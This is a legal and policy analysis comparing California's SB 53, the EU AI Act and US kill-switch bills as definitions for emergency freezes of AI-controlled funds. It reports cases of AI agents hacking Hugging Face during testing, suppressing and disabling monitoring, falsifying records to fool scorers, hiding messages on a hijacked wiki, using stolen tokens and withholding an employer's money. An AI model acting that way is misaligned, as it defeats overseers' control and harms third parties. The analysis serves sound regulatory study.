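SB 53 was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. But Newsom's veto message agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists the changes legislators made to SB 53 in response to its opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and reduced certain categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". The analysis does not name the categories, but they are most likely the weights and loss-of-control limbs of the definition. It also describes the reporting system as a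 way to find and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which only the deception limb could do after the change.

An older or broader definition of a critical safety incident seems to have survived in the same law's whistleblower chapter. Under that definition, a theft of model weights counts if it causes any damage to or loss of property, and the model doesn't have to be above the computing threshold. The definition helps decide which employees the law protects, but doesn't affect what a company must report. California's legislature has therefore already defined the same term differently for different purposes.

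### Who reports and who decides

The developer decides for itself whether a critical safety incident has occurred. It must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Three of the four limbs of that definition require harm to have occurred, so under those limbs the developer's report can warn of further harm but not of the first harm.

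SB 53 sets no standard of proof for the developer. The duty to report begins on "discovering" an incident, which leaves unclear what a company must do when it only suspects one. A company that wanted to delay could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it had confirmed every element of the definition. For whistleblowers, by contrast, SB 53 uses the familiar test of "reasonable cause to believe".

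A report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. The freight company's duty manager had more information than that on Saturday night. The office must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it cannot order anyone to do anything or formally find that an incident occurred, so the law has no equivalent of the certifier in an emergency power.

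Enforcement is limited too. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. The freight company has no duty to report, because it did not train the model its agent runs on.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

The first public test came on 10 August 2026, when the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the intrusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

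That is a fair description of the law, and the state has little need for a report each time someone breaks into an AI company's email. But the answer is weaker here because OpenAI's own models carried out the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, doubted that the reporting system was working at all. She told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena had already gone through the definition element by element in July. Since nobody had died or suffered an injury and the financial harm was limited, only the deception limb could apply. They thought its elements were met to very different degrees:

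- The models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen information after getting past its restrictions. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and nothing public at that point showed that they had tried to hide it.
- The attack arguably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
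- Demonstrating "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest part. Autonomous hacking ability does make worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in AI, and a cheap intrusion that injured nobody is a long way from a mass-casualty event.

They concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the intrusion. Their broader objection is that a developer often has to investigate an event before it can know whether a model deceived it or whether the event points to greater danger, but the report is supposed to prompt that kind of investigation.

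Evidence on deception has grown since the hearing. METR's August report showed that some agents had falsified records of their own actions. But they seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a test's scorer is one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* describes a closer match. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

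The risk element is no easier to prove than before, partly because SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for "increased" risk. A developer judging its own case can therefore choose the baseline that suits it. The intrusion showed a great deal of new risk compared with what the public knew in June, but it may have shown much less compared with what OpenAI knew, since the company was running the tests because it already suspected that its models were good at hacking.

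Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" in the same terms as California's law, so an event that falls outside California's definition falls outside theirs too.

### OpenAI's request to widen the law

In late August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

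This trigger is based on behaviour and requires no minimum amount of damage. It would easily cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is too narrow to cover some other events. It misses the treasury agent that keeps its employer's money, because no third party's security controls are involved. The word "could" also makes the trigger very broad in other cases, because much ordinary hacking practice inside a sealed test could bypass a third party's controls if it took place elsewhere.

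In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, argues that the extra monitoring costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He adds that the safeguards may be necessary anyway. The commercial motive is a reason to read the proposed wording carefully, but the gap in SB 53 exists regardless.

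Newsom's office defended the existing law to Mission Local, saying its drafters meant it to change with evolving threats. But the yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report. The state's Department of Technology has no duty to recommend changes to the definition of "critical safety incident", which failed in July.

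### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither the front page nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so a claim under it could in principle rest on a breach of SB 53. The opening paragraphs instead allege that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not.

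A public nuisance is, roughly, an activity that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the community. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears rogue agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

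Neither legal basis requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a judge can order a company to change how it works. These broad powers are tolerable because the state must prove its case in court, where OpenAI can respond. But this process is slow. The state sued four months after the attack, whereas the freight company's official had until about midnight to act.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of those events as a "loss of control" unless it caused a death or an injury. Bonta's office used subpoenas to seek the details and complains that it received mostly public material and redacted summaries. Other states have also relied on general law. A coalition of attorneys general cited consumer protection and data privacy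 statutes in a letter to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The six test cases

| Test case | Closest limb | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Deception | Doubtful that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk; the state says it fell below the threshold |
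| Mythos 5 and the software project | Deception | The model deceived a volunteer and the public, not its developer, Anthropic |
| Strangers' accounts used for computing power | Catastrophe, through theft | The computing power was worth very little |
| Treasury agent keeping $40 million | Catastrophe, through theft or evading its user's control | The sum is 4% of the $1 billion threshold |
| Knight Capital | None | The software was not a frontier model, and the loss was under half the threshold |
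| Protest group's fund | None | The organisers keep control, and nobody suffers harm |

The definition correctly excludes Knight Capital and the protest fund, but this is weak evidence that it works, because it also excludes, or probably excludes, every other case.

The Mythos 5 result comes from the phrase "against the frontier developer". The first to be deceived may be a government tester or a business customer rather than the developer. Replacing the phrase with "against its developer, its operator or anyone testing it" would cover lies told to AISI's staff, but not lies told to the volunteer.

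SB 53's list of conduct works better without the $1 billion threshold. "Evading the control of its user" would cover the treasury agent but not the protest fund, whose agent has always obeyed its organisers, or Knight's software, which did not evade anyone's control. The theft wording is riskier, because a freeze law that copied it would cover ordinary AI-assisted crime, which police already have powers to deal with. If a criminal sets an agent to steal from strangers and then leaves it alone, the agent is acting with no meaningful human oversight, even though the criminal can stop it at any time.

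SB 53 might also exclude a modern version of Knight Capital's trading loss, because it does not count lost equity value as damage or loss. The legislature presumably meant falls in a company's own share price. But if a firm's AI agent bought billions of dollars of shares at bad prices, the firm would lose money because the shares were worth less than it paid, and a developer could argue that the exclusion covers that loss.

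### A trigger for reports and a trigger for power

Arnold and Llerena argue that the breadth of a definition should depend on the legal consequences it triggers. Where the duty is light, as in all the state reporting laws, the definition can cover a wide range of events, including unexpected ones that caused no harm. They would keep the narrow categories for heavier duties. They are comparing kinds of disclosure, but their reasoning applies more strongly to a freeze, which can stop a business from paying its staff.

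By the earlier calculation of when to act, reporting an event should require much less certainty than freezing funds. Suppose an unnecessary report costs a company $10,000 in staff time, while a missing one allows $1 million of avoidable damage. The company should report whenever the chance of a real event is above about 1%. For the freight company's funds, the equivalent figure was 10% for a weekend freeze and 50% for a three-month freeze. A definition that one company's events met 80 times a year might therefore be reasonable for requiring reports, but would not be for triggering emergency freezes.

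Wider uses of "loss of control" make this worse. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five AI companies, applies the phrase to events in which models acted without human intervention. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. It also refers to reports of thousands of such events. Regulators might well want to hear about many of them, but few would justify freezing funds.

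SB 53's narrow definition would not necessarily suit a freeze, because it is narrow mainly about how much harm has already happened, and a freeze is useful before the harm is complete. A definition can also be narrow about who ignored whose order, what an official must prove, or which wallet she may block, without making her wait for deaths or a billion-dollar loss. Some of SB 53's other conditions would be hard to check in time. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, so an official could not have shown that a "frontier model" was involved.

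The rule that courts should construe SB 53 liberally would also be an awkward fit for a freeze law. Reading a reporting duty broadly creates some extra paperwork for companies, but courts tend to be stricter with powers over people's property. Copying both the definition and the instruction to read it broadly into a freeze law would encourage stretching the definition.

Using the same definition for incident reports and fund freezes could also damage the reporting system. A company that knew its report might freeze a customer's funds, or its own, would have a strong reason to decide that an event fell just short of the definition, and under SB 53 the company makes that decision.

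## The EU's "serious incident", compared with California's term

The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to report certain events, which it calls "serious incidents". Its definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of money, so it would probably cover the treasury agent that keeps its employer's $40 million, which California's definition misses. But the EU definition depends on the harm that followed and hardly at all on how the AI system behaved, so a freeze law that borrowed it could be used in many cases where nobody lost control of anything.

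### The four kinds of harm

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" must lead, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
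- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have widely criticised this. The fullest explanation of them is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published in September 2025, several weeks after the Act's deadline. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none appears to have come out. The draft is not binding and covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it is good evidence of how officials would read the terms.

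Serious harm to one person's health is enough for a serious incident in the EU. The Commission would count a hospital stay, a temporary impairment of a body function or a serious psychological illness. The loss-of-control part of California's definition covers any bodily injury, so the EU requires a slightly worse injury, but it does not require proof that control was lost.

For infrastructure, the Commission reads "serious" broadly enough to include a disruption of social and economic activities. "Irreversible" is much harder to satisfy. The Commission's examples include equipment that would take years to replace and financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. An attack that permanently destroyed a bank's ledger would qualify, but thousands of purchasing agents jamming a payment network for two days would not, because the network would then work again. In a freeze law, "irreversible"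 would cause the same trouble as "extremely costly or impossible" does in the 2026 definition of loss of control. For incident reports, the Commission says a company that is still unsure after two days should send an initial report anyway.

The part of the definition that covers rights is the only one without the word "serious", and read literally it would cover a single unlawful refusal of a loan. The Commission therefore proposes to count only infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. That filter is sensible for reports but would produce odd results as a trigger for a freeze. If a lender's AI system both scored applicants and paid out the loans, and it discriminated in this way, a serious incident would have occurred and the loan account would hold AI-controlled funds. An official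 could then freeze the account, which would stop loans to everyone, including the people the law was meant to protect.

The part of the definition that covers property harm matters most for money. In the Commission's reading, harm is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The amount of damage is not decisive, but it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Because the minimum is a percentage, just over €40 of damage to an €800 laptop would meet it, while an €800 million factory would need more than €40 million of damage. Under a footnote, assessments of seriousness should generally take account of scale and monetary value, so an official could disregard the laptop but would not be required to.

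It is less clear whether money counts as property at all. Phrases such as "cost of repair" suggest that the Commission had physical objects in mind. But money is property in most legal settings, and the owner of a stolen stablecoin loses all of its value, so the loss exceeds 5%.

### How far "indirectly" reaches

In the Commission's draft, an incident is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Secondary effects count, such as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on the result gives the patient the wrong treatment. The Commission limits this to systems used for their intended purpose or misused in foreseeable ways, and excludes harm from unexpected user errors.

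A chain of this kind can be very long. Suppose the protest group's agent pays for buses, the buses bring people who block the main road, an ambulance arrives late and a patient dies. Without the payment, the death would not have happened as it did. The definition excludes this case only because it requires an "incident or malfunctioning", and the agent did what the organisers wanted. But the Act does not define "incident". The Commission describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance and lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. An official who disliked the protest could find something unexpected in the agent's records, such as a bus booked twice, and call it an incident.

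### Two reporting tracks

The Act has two duties to report serious incidents, each with its own regulator. So far, only one seems to matter in practice.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own names. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or score people for credit, and AI components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody died. The limit is two days for critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", roughly, breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states.

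Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, suspicion of a link is enough. "Reasonable likelihood" probably requires more than reasonable suspicion and less than a preponderance of the evidence. A freeze law could use a standard at about that level for the first days of a freeze, but the EU standard applies to whether the AI system contributed to the harm, not whether it was out of control.

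Article 73 would rarely apply to AI-controlled funds. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include managing a company's spare cash or buying freight services. It does include credit scoring and insurance pricing, but for those the Commission's draft would require reports under the AI Act only for infringements of rights. Other incidents would be reported under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on technical failures at financial firms.

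The start date of Article 73 is also uncertain. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days earlier the Digital Omnibus came into force, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes as the first major amendment to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its own date may formally be unchanged. But companies have nothing to report under it until the rules that make a system high-risk apply, and the postponement appears to cover those rules too. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027.

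Article 55 is already in use. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). That is a tenth of California's threshold. As of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

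The Act does not turn "undue delay" into days, but the Code of Practice does, for companies that choose to sign it. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
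| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its AI is connected to it. It must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Stolen weights and near misses

The five-day category is more useful for a freeze than anything in Article 3(49) because it includes self-exfiltration, in which a model obtains its own weights from secure storage or sends them elsewhere. A model that has done this may be able to run where its developer cannot switch it off, and the Code requires the developer to report it even if no one has been hurt. The corresponding part of California's definition applies only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

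Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company could therefore argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident until they lead to one of the four harms that Article 3(49) does list. The counterargument is that Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, as the European Commission observes in its draft guidance, and that the Code and the Commission's guidelines fill in the meaning for models. The counterargument seems stronger. On the company's reading, the five-day deadline would apply only to breaches that had also caused one of the other harms, and it would be strange to name self-exfiltration specifically in such a narrow rule.

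Even so, a drafter could not copy this category unchanged. It covers a foreign spy stealing weights as fully as a model copying itself, and the two cases call for different emergency powers. It is also no help with openly published weights, which are not kept in secure storage. If the freight company's agent runs on a model with published weights, it could copy itself to the rented servers without exfiltrating anything.

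The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. It sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A company includes any pattern of them it finds in its report on an incident that did happen. So if an agent tried to exfiltrate its own weights and a firewall stopped it, the company might not have to tell the AI Office promptly, even though a regulator would learn a lot from the attempt.

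### Who decides, and what they can order

Under both tracks, the company first decides whether its system or model was involved and whether the harm was serious. A business that uses a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, which the Commission's draft takes to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not reply within 24 hours, the business takes over the provider's reporting duties. At the freight company, this rule would have put the duty manager in charge of reporting by Sunday night or Monday morning, even if the agent's supplier did not cooperate.

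After receiving a report under Article 73, the national authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures". Under the product safety regulation to which Article 73 refers, these can include ordering companies to withdraw or recall a product. For a property loss, the company has up to 15 days to report, so the two deadlines add up to 22 days. The rules encourage the company and the authority to act sooner, but the freight company lost $300,000 in one evening.

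Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, gain access to it and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

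None of these bodies can freeze money. Withdrawing a model from the European market is a poor substitute, because it would not affect a copy already running on rented servers and paying for them from its own wallet. The Act also gives no one the job of certifying that a serious incident has occurred. The authorities can investigate a company and order changes to its products, but the Act does not make any emergency power depend on a formal finding of a serious incident.

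It would be worth borrowing Article 73's rule that a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft gives editing log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such alterations. Log files may be the only evidence of whether a runaway agent or a thief moved the funds. The rule need not delay a repair for long, since the provider only has to notify the authorities first.

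### The EU and the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, which has signed the Code, reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the Centre for European Policy, argues that the EU AI Act probably did not cover the incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the main driver of the intrusion was a research model it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. He compares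 this with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as passenger flights.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) takes the opposite view of this intrusion, but says that future ones may not be reportable. There are at least three ways to argue that the duty applied. First, two models took part, and Faegre Drinker distinguishes one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the unreleased model. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI owed reports about it whatever the status of the other model. Second, the European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that a model in internal use can fall under the rules if that use is essential to a service for customers or affects the rights of people in the EU, though a research test fits this awkwardly. Third, Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the agents reached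 the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it probably does not cover an escape.

The argument about Sol looks the best of the three, but under it the same attack on the same victim might not have been reportable if OpenAI had happened to test only the unreleased model. A freeze should not depend on whether the model involved is on sale in Europe, which nobody outside OpenAI could have checked on 16 July.

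Two less damaging episodes show how companies treat the definition when the harm is small. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, making roughly 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the episode. This conflict is unresolved and may come down to timing or to what counts as a formal report. In the other episode, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. The Commission told Euractiv it had received no formal report of this. OpenAI said the agents had used the library for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit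 a security flaw.

The wiki case is the harder one for the definition. For two months the agents did something nobody intended, but they stole nothing and caused no measured harm. As The Next Web points out, behaviour like this has no obvious reporting deadline.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Office had sent such requests but did not name the companies. By then three months had passed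 since the intrusion, and the regulator was still asking how the models had been contained. That pace is reasonable for enforcing safety rules but much too slow for a freeze.

### The definition and the six test cases

A freeze law that copied Article 3(49) and the Code's cybersecurity category, without the conditions about high-risk uses and models on the market, would have very different results from one that used California's term.

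The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach because the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers. The case is weaker under Article 3(49) alone, since it would depend on the private data they took and whether this infringed people's rights on a large enough scale. Timing would be the larger problem, because if OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the Code's reporting deadline was 25 July, 12 days after the attack ended.

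Claude Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a software project is closer to a near miss, because the maintainer refused the code. The fake accounts did deceive people, but deception is not one of the four harms. The agent that used strangers' access tokens would almost certainly fall outside the definition too, unless officials treated any unauthorised login as a serious breach. These are two of the clearest cases of an AI system exceeding its limits, and both fall outside the definition because they did little harm.

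The treasury agent's conduct would probably count as harm to property under the EU definition. The tokens are intact, but the company cannot spend them, so they no longer serve the purpose for which it bought them. An opposing lawyer could reply that a delay in recovering money is not harm to property. The Commission's factors include permanence, and nobody knows yet whether the agent will return the money. An official could reasonably find harm to property, but would be stretching a provision written mostly for damaged objects.

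The Act would not cover Knight Capital's 2012 software because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and Knight's program followed fixed rules. If an AI agent made the same mistake today and cost its owner more than $460 million, the malfunction would fit the definition of a serious incident better than the treasury agent's case does, although a freeze would be the wrong remedy.

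The protest fund falls outside the EU's definition as long as its agent works properly. But the agent might accidentally publish the names of 5,000 donors. EU data protection law is intended to protect a fundamental right, and a breach affecting 5,000 people may well count as large-scale. A government could then freeze the fund, citing the breach of its donors' privacy.

### The two laws side by side

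| | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Death, serious harm to health, lasting disruption of infrastructure, infringement of rights, serious harm to property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or bodily injury; damage to property only as part of a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer |
| Size of harm | No figure in the Act; the Commission's draft suggests more than 5% of the purchase price for property | One death or injury under two limbs; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion to reach catastrophic risk |
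| Causation | "Directly or indirectly"; a reasonable likelihood is enough to require a report | The event must cause or result in the harm; no stated standard of proof |
| Near misses | No separate report; patterns go into the report on an actual incident | Only the deception limb can apply without harm |
| Testing | Research and testing before release are exempt; the extent of this is in dispute | The deception limb excepts evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour |
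| Who decides | The provider, then a national authority or the AI Office | The developer; no state body makes a finding |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Consequence | Investigation, and possibly restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover for breaking the rules | The state can pass the report on; penalties of up to $1 million for breaking the rules |

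The two laws set very different thresholds for financial loss. In California, a purely financial event would have to exceed $1 billion, so the treasury agent's $40 million falls far short. The EU's suggested minimum is a 5% loss of value, and a company that cannot use any of its tokens has lost all of their value for as long as that lasts. Even the emptying of one person's savings account might count in the EU.

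The EU's broad definition does little harm when it only triggers a duty to report. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. If the same definition allowed officials to freeze accounts, any biased loan system or broken warehouse robot could be grounds for a freeze.

A sum between the two would not solve the problem. With a floor of $10 million, a freeze law would cover the treasury agent and exclude the laptop, but it would also cover the modern version of Knight's trading loss and exclude the freight company's agent. Raising or lowering the floor changes how large an event must be, but a faulty agent can lose as much money as a disobedient one. The EU definition has no element that distinguishes them. California's has one, in its wording on evading control, but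 ties it to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

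## Bills that would let the US government stop an AI system

The California and EU definitions mainly determine what companies must report. Since September 2025, members of Congress and one AI company have drafted bills that define dangerous AI behaviour, and most of them would let the federal government stop a model. None would freeze money, but they are the closest drafts to a freeze law because their drafters had to decide what an official must find before giving an order and who must obey it.

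### How an ordinary bug becomes a loss of control

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" with a list of seven behaviours. Any one of them is enough. An AI system meets the definition if it:

- behaves contrary to its instruction or programming;
- deviates from rules its designers or operators have set;
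- alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation;
- operates beyond the scope they intended;
- pursues goals different from theirs;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

If a hotel tells its AI booking assistant never to offer more than 20% off, and the assistant misreads a date and offers 30%, it has behaved contrary to its instruction. That counts as a loss-of-control scenario, even though the hotel can correct the price or switch the assistant off within a minute. A lawyer for the hotel could argue that the word "otherwise" in the last item shows that all seven behaviours must be harmful to humanity. But the bill attaches that condition to only one of them, and a judge would probably not extend it to the other six.

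The bill's broad definition does little harm because it supports a testing programme rather than a stop order. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy, which would estimate how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes loss-of-control scenarios. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers have good reason to count even small acts of disobedience, which may predict larger ones, but an official with power to shut a model down needs a definition that excludes the small ones.

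### The four covered incidents in the Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the Hugging Face intrusion, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their most expensive systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a company to use it after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

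- Interference: "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system.
- Harm: conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment: the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines separately.

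The $100 million threshold is a tenth of the sum in the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, but it applies only to the harm limb. The other three limbs concern the model's behaviour and require no damage, so a company whose model disabled its own monitoring could not defend itself by showing that no harm followed. The incident OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents it used internally suppressed monitoring alerts, would probably qualify, though it falls well short of any threshold in SB 53.

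Two of the behaviour limbs are loosely drafted. The interference limb does not specify who must interfere, so an employee who pulled out the wrong cable during a shutdown could cause a covered incident even if the AI system did nothing unusual. It also requires the instruction to be lawful without specifying who may give it. The concealment limb has no minimum size and does not define concealment. A coding agent that cleared a full log folder might have been hiding an action from a monitor or just freeing disk space, and it is hard to establish which, even with access to the model's reasoning.

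### What counts as an unintended goal

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal "that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill gives four examples. The system might disobey an instruction in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, alter its safety restrictions without authorisation, subvert monitoring or shutdown, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights.

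Three of the examples closely resemble items on the Hawley-Blumenthal list, but the newer wording is narrower. It includes disobedience only where the stakes are high, and every example must involve an unintended goal. It would not cover the hotel's booking assistant, because the assistant was still trying to sell rooms at prices the hotel allowed and got one price wrong.

Whether an event qualifies depends largely on the word "goal", which the bill doesn't define. The agent that used strangers' access tokens in May was, as far as anyone knows, trying to finish work that OpenAI had given it. If "goal" means only the final aim, OpenAI intended it, and no loss of control occurred under the bill. If it also means the smaller aims an agent sets itself along the way, such as "obtain more computing power", the case qualifies, but so would many ordinary mistakes, because agents constantly set themselves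 small aims and some of them are foolish. The bill's four examples don't settle this, because they follow the word "including", which courts usually read as introducing illustrations rather than a complete list.

The phrase "developer or operator" is also ambiguous. On the more natural reading, a goal is unintended only if neither of them intended it. On the other reading, a goal is unintended if either of them did not intend it. A fraudster who got a model to write scam emails would then have created a loss-of-control scenario, because the developer never intended scams. Police have long dealt with fraud without emergency powers over AI. Replacing the phrase with "neither the developer nor the operator" would remove the second reading with no drawback.

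### A finding with no standard of proof

The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the certification, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred", but the bill does not state how sure the Secretary must be or what evidence is needed. No judge takes part before the order is issued.

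The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it has to obey in the meantime. She then has five days to answer, and if she doesn't, the request is denied. A company could therefore wait a week for a first response from the person who issued the order. It has 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill doesn't specify whether doing so suspends the order. Appeals courts can generally pause an agency's decision while they review it, but the company would have to persuade the court first. The bill sets no standard for the court's review, so the court would probably ask only whether the Secretary's finding was reasonable on the evidence she had, and a few consistent log files might be enough. The bill also sets no expiry date for the order, so one based on a weekend's evidence could stand for months.

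Several other provisions limit the power. The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it can be as narrow as suspending one account. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, so evidence for a later review should survive. The Secretary must also report her finding to Congress. These protections are useful, but they mostly apply after the finding is made and do little to ensure that it is right.

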